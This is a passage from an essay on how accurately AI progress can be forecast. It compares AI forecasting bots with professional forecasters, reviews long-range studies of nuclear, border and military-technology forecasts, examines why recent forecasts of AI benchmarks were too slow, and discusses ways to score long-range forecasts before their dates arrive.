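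However, each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest. With hundreds of entrants, somebody will do very well by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five. If a tenth of the serious entrants were AI systems no better than the people, that would happen less than 1% of the time. But the human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and an AI can easily update every forecast daily, while a person with a job may not. The result is good evidence that AI beats most people who enter such contests, and weaker evidence that it beats the best human forecasters.

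Metaculus tests that more directly by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", with a team of the ten best bots. Its points are based on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A bot score of −20 means, roughly, that on a typical yes-or-no question the bots gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did. The table combines results from Metaculus for the earlier seasons and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, for the latest:

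| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935. The gap of 0.26 points per question is tiny, and chance alone would nearly always produce a larger gap. But the interval includes a lead of about six points for either side. The summer result was also less precise than the spring one, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the bots improved in between.

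The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. But the bots' score got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though AI models were presumably getting better, so a change from one season to the next can be misleading.

The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four individual Pros beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Although the two teams were about equal, someone hiring only one forecaster might still prefer a top Pro.

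In February, Metaculus (2026) made a trajectory prediction that AI would overtake its wider community of forecasters by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. The summer result suggests that mid-2027 is plausible or even a little late. The Cup result doesn't show whether the April date was right, because the projection was based on models answering a standard prompt, whereas developers can build much more elaborate systems for the Cup.

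### Why short-range questions are easier

Forecasters can measure their skill at predicting the next few months because there are many questions to score. In its Spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus scored forecasts on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. If errors on different questions are independent, quadrupling the number of questions halves the uncertainty in the average score. Forecasts of the first Superhuman AI Researcher can be scored against only one result.

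The results also arrive while they are still useful. ForecastBench gives a new system a preliminary rank about ten days after its developers submit it, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved. Metaculus runs a small bot tournament every two weeks, according to its *FutureEval* (2026). Developers can get results even faster by asking an AI to forecast a past event using only the information available beforehand. They can then change its instructions and ask again, which they couldn't do with a person, who would remember the outcome. This works only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training.

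Many short-range questions also have usable base rates, because legislatures have voted on many bills and oil has had a daily price for decades. Over a few months, people have less time to change their plans and base rates have less time to go out of date. If the process behind a series changes on average once every two years, it has only a 12% chance of changing in the next three months. These advantages don't guarantee good forecasts about AI itself, which the same kinds of forecaster have repeatedly underestimated.

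Release dates are the clearest exception, because a company can change one overnight for reasons that outsiders can't see. Training schedules can also change suddenly. On 30 November, Anthropic decided to delay pre-training by at least six weeks, so anyone who had confidently predicted the day before that it would start its next model on schedule was wrong, however well they understood the technology. If releases happened at random, a past average of one every two months would give a 39% chance of a release in the next 30 days. But companies don't choose their dates at random. Their staff know much more about the plans than forecasters do, and some of them can change the dates.

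A short delay in a model's release can make a short-term forecast of benchmark scores wrong. The frontier ECI score rises in jumps when companies release models. Suppose a forecaster predicts the highest score on 31 March, expecting a model due on 28 March to raise the record by four points. If the company postpones the release to 4 April, the forecast will be four points too high even though the trend hasn't changed. Forecasters can reduce this error by predicting the score of the company's next model, whenever it appears, and separately estimating the probability that it will be released by a given date.

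## How accuracy changes with distance

Hardly any long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, so most of the evidence on how accuracy falls with distance comes from politics and military technology. Scores for short-range and long-range forecasts in those fields are hard to compare, because the questions usually differ. For example, it may be easier to predict whether a border will move in the next 25 years than what oil will cost next month.

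The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters". *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes the finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. However, the organisers had chosen questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, and most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The result suggests that good forecasters keep their lead for most of a year, but it doesn't show whether they keep it for ten years.

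### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who studied world politics for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 each judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these topics because they change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance of being accurate.

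The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case a probability of change equal to the observed frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
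| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Always predicting no change would have scored 0.12 here, so a score of 0.05 is less impressive than in most contests, where it would be superb. The nuclear experts' error was about a third as large as the true-frequency rule's at ten years and half as large at 25. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the same rule fell from about a third at five and ten years to about an eighth at 25, and experts did no better than other forecasters.

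Accuracy fell with distance on both topics, but more slowly on the one where experts had an early lead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this may be a general pattern, though two topics are too few to establish it. One possible reason for the difference is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while secession depends on politics, which is less well understood.

The nuclear result also depends on just three countries. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only candidates to change status, and they count as five cases out of 42 because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. Over 25 years, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the candidates that changed and 9% to the rest. That is impressive, but a single nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated their advantage in the scoring. The forecasters also worked in a hurry, on a scale with steps of ten percentage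 points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study is good evidence that 25-year forecasts can beat simple rules on some questions, but Tetlock chose slow-moving variables, and AI capability is nearly the opposite.

### Military technology and the choice of grading rule

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a more optimistic result. They collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four graders for each. The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

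Kott and Perconti describe an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at ranges of 11 years or more, compared with 38% or 39% at shorter ranges. Much of the gap between that 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76% probably comes from the grading. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast distance on either side, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, at least as a tested prototype, so a device that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. Forecasts of AI milestones are meant to predict dates, so the stricter rule is more relevant to them.

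Kott and Perconti's graders could give partial credit, and had to guess what some of the vaguer statements meant. Kott and Perconti also calculated that 89% of the statements were right if naming a promising direction of research was enough. They didn't count important technologies that the sources had failed to predict. They also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, so it's unclear whether a layperson who assumed that everything in army laboratories in 1995 would work by 2020 would have scored nearly as well or much worse.

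Open Philanthropy studied old long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn much from them. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The internet made that true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Anyone grading such a forecast afterwards has to choose an interpretation, already knowing which one would make it correct. Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecasters were too confident. Someone whose statements came true 76% of the time was overconfident if they had felt 95% sure, but underconfident if they had felt 60% sure.

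Older forecasts were also more accurate for information technology than for other kinds. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel grade 100 forecasts from 1967 about the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but in computers and communications the figure was about 80%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends already under way in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of computing power, but less helpful for estimating how much computing power an automated researcher needs.

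### The record on AI

An early test with published probabilities was a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June 2022, less than a year ahead. Their largest errors were on the two tests of language models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%, a level they had expected around 2025. On a test of general knowledge, they expected 57% and the best score was 67%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could resist tampering, and their forecast for video recognition was nearly right.

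Forecasts about the next few years are easier to grade than those from 1964, because most concern numbers. Todd compared several with events up to October 2026. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could include his own forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming-contest problems.

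| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
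| Frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 (Todd) | $225 billion | Probably too high |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures differ from his in two places. It reports 33% for LiveCodeBench Pro and dates the three-hour horizon to 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The forecasts were too low by either set of figures.

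The most striking miss is the AI Impacts median of about 2054 for a major open mathematics problem, from a survey in December 2024. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Problem 21 months later. The median didn't rule out such an early solution, but a forecaster with that median who assumed the same chance every year would have given only about a 4% probability to a solution by September 2026.

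The grade is provisional because nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks that could take several years. He gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which would earn him a very poor Brier score of 0.86 if the proof counts and an excellent 0.005 if no proof does. The grade also depends on the question's wording. The institute that offers the prize waits at least two years after publication before it considers an award, so a question about winning the prize by the end of 2027 would resolve as no even if the proof is correct. The case for a miss doesn't depend on one proof, though, since Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

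### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues compared their scenario with events and estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of its pace, or about 11 to 14 months of the scenario in the 16 months since publication. That is close for such an aggressive forecast, especially one that was faster than their own medians. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

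Company leaders also mostly predicted progress too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen across the software industry, though Anthropic itself came much closer. His forecast has the same defect as the ones from 1964, because he didn't specify whose code he meant.

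Leaders' forecasts are also hard to compare with other people's because leaders see models months before release, so their six-month forecasts may partly describe something that already exists. That advantage disappears over longer distances, while their interest in attracting investors remains. Nobody has tested whether the same delay factor of one to three applies to a five-year forecast, but if it did, the event would arrive after five to 15 years.

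Some forecasts were about right. Most panellists expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only about six percentage points too high.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

In early 2025, it was unclear whether growth would continue at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the old rate. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the two trends, and he attributes part of his error to this because the faster trend continued.

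The midpoint of Epoch AI's two growth rates, 8.3 and 15.5 ECI points a year, is 11.9. After 18 months, a forecaster who used it would be about five points too low, or roughly one doubling of the time horizon, and would expect the current level about five months later than it arrived. That error could account for the forecasts of the 80% horizon and revenue, but not for FrontierMath, where models nearly reached in 2026 the score that Todd expected in 2030.

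There was a case for choosing the midpoint, since it is the average outcome if the two trends are equally likely. But a forecaster who uses it on ten benchmarks will underestimate progress on nearly all of them if the fast trend continues, and overestimate it if that trend stops.

His other explanation is that he misread the scale at low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he tended to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%. On the S-curves that forecasters usually fit, the same improvement in log-odds takes a model from 10% to about 18%, so his corrected comparison is nearly right.

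This mistake matters most for benchmarks with low scores, such as FrontierMath in 2025, but even there it leaves much of the miss unexplained. Todd's forecasts of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 imply that log-odds would rise by a little over 1 a year. They rose by about 3.2 in the nine months to September 2026, roughly four times as fast. Log-odds are imprecise near the top of a scale, but a forecaster who had read the scale correctly and assumed Todd's rate would still have predicted far too little progress.

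Astral Codex Ten describes a more general explanation: starting from a base rate usually works best, but in AI a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computation, may have been the better guide. This explanation fits Todd's account that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less.

The mathematics forecast fits this pattern too. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems in the quarter-century after the prizes were announced, a rate of about 4% a year. The 5% chance that top forecasters gave AI in summer 2026 is close to that. They may have reached it another way, but someone who started from the human record and adjusted slightly would give the same figure. Where a measured series existed, however, a base rate could work, and the difficulty was choosing which history to take it from. The growth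 rate since 2024 was itself a base rate, and forecasters who extended it did fairly well.

The ranking of groups is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks. If every question depends on the same underlying growth, and that growth turns out to be fast, the most optimistic group will rank first whatever its reasons. A year of slow growth would have reversed the order and put the superforecasters ahead.

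### Whether the misses count once or many times

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that the misses may need no special explanation, since even good forecasters are sometimes wrong and several correlated misses may amount to one. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, ten misses with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Chance alone could also explain Todd's panel forecasts, where three of five outcomes fell inside his intervals. If he meant the intervals to contain 80% of outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with independent errors would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

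The explanation accounts less well for repeated errors in the same direction. Forecasters can start again each year from the latest scores, so an unexpected jump in one year shouldn't make their forecasts for the next year too slow. If errors in either direction were equally likely and each year were independent, the chance of forecasts being too slow in all five years from 2022 to 2026 would be about 3%. The repeated errors suggest that forecasters updated their estimates of AI capability but not of its rate of growth. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

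If forecasters have raised both the level and the growth rate to match the evidence, progress is as likely to be slower than they now predict as faster, so they have no reason to expect "reversion to the mean". They should expect their new forecasts to be too fast only if they have overcorrected, for instance by adding extra years of progress because everyone was wrong last time.

Of these explanations, splitting the difference best fits modest errors on measured series, and starting from the human record best fits misses on one-off achievements that had no series. Misreading the scale adds to the error on hard benchmarks. Forecasters who split the difference were responding to a single change, the faster growth since 2024, so they would have underestimated the pace of progress on many questions at once.

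### From one year to ten

Suppose one forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 15 points a year through 2036. Another expects the same until late 2029 and then five points a year, because companies run short of money for chips. They would have made identical predictions for 2025 and 2026 and beaten the superforecasters. By late 2036 their forecasts are 70 points apart, which is about 14 doublings of the time horizon by the usual rule of thumb. The recent misses are evidence against forecasts of a slowdown in 2025, but they don't help in choosing between these two.

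One-year accuracy is also a poor test of the skill needed for longer forecasts. In the random-walk formula, with three years of data, uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for only 25% of the error variance at one year but 77% at ten years. A method that uses the latest scores carefully but estimates the growth rate poorly could therefore rank first on one-year forecasts every year and still do badly over a decade. The formula also leaves out changes in the growth rate itself, which make the gap larger.

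Tetlock and colleagues' results are some evidence on the other side, because the nuclear experts who led at ten years still led at 25. Their knowledge of which governments wanted a bomb stayed useful. A forecaster of AI progress might have similarly durable knowledge, perhaps of how computation turns into capability. But Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that the best short-range forecasters may be more vulnerable to a sudden change in how often events happen, because they rely more on steady risks adding up over time. AI forecasters often face such changes.

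The two short-range kinds of prediction differ from milestone forecasts in more than distance:

| | Trajectory prediction | Event prediction | Long-range milestone forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved cases | Dozens, but highly correlated | Hundreds in one tournament | Almost none for AI |
| Delay before feedback | Weeks to about a year | Days to months | Years to decades |
| Main source of error | A change in growth, or a late model release | Misjudging a one-off decision | The unknown target, and changes in the trend |
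| Exposure to reactions | Low, unless companies train for the test | Low, unless the forecast reaches the people deciding | High |
| Means of scoring | Distance from the measured value, and how often intervals contain it | Brier or logarithmic score | Brier score once the date arrives, and substitutes until then |

### Scoring before the date arrives

Part of a milestone forecast can be scored every year, since each year that passes without the milestone is an outcome, but it takes a long time to learn much from these scores. If one forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year, another gives it 2%, and it doesn't arrive, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0004. The second forecaster does slightly better, and would do so every year until the milestone arrived.

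Intermediate indicators work faster if the people who disagree choose them together. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that rival camps make "reputational bets", in which each side states in advance how likely it thinks a result is and how much that result would change its mind. If one camp gives an indicator a 50% chance of appearing and the other gives it 10%, the odds in favour of the first camp rise fivefold if it appears and fall by a little under half if it doesn't.

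Most benchmark scores are poor indicators of which AGI forecast is more accurate, because forecasters whose dates are decades apart often expect nearly the same scores next year. A better indicator might be whether AI can design evaluations that METR's researchers consider useful, since it couldn't in November 2026 and people disagree about how soon it will. Forecasters also have to agree that the indicator is relevant to the milestone, and they often disagree about exactly that.

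**Backtests** apply a forecasting method to the past, using only what was known at the time. The record of AI capability is too short to test long forecasts this way. METR's series, for example, starts in 2019, so it doesn't yet cover ten years. Researchers could test the method on older technologies instead, but they already know which trends lasted, and that could bias which technologies they choose.

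AI forecasters offer another way to test long-range forecasts, without waiting decades for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast them. Such tests are vulnerable to leakage, meaning that information from after the supposed forecast date reaches the forecaster. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, warns that developers' stated knowledge cut-offs may be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer facts. Even modest leakage can spoil a test. If an AI would have a Brier score of 0.20 without leakage but knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, its score improves to 0.16, which could be mistaken for a real gain in skill. ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about future events, but researchers then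 have to wait for the outcomes.

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another without waiting for the outcome. Someone who sees a steady 10% risk in each five-year period should give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Many people give much less because they barely adjust for the longer period. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but in Tetlock's study the forecasters who came closer to the correct calculation tended to be more accurate.

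**Scoring forecasters against one another** doesn't require a known outcome. In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and the closest prediction wins. If people expect the other group to work hard and reason well, their best strategy is to do the same. The method discourages careless and attention-seeking answers, which is useful for questions that won't resolve for 30 years, but it also rewards any error the whole group shares. In December 2024, the winning answer to the question about a major unsolved mathematics problem would have been about 2054.
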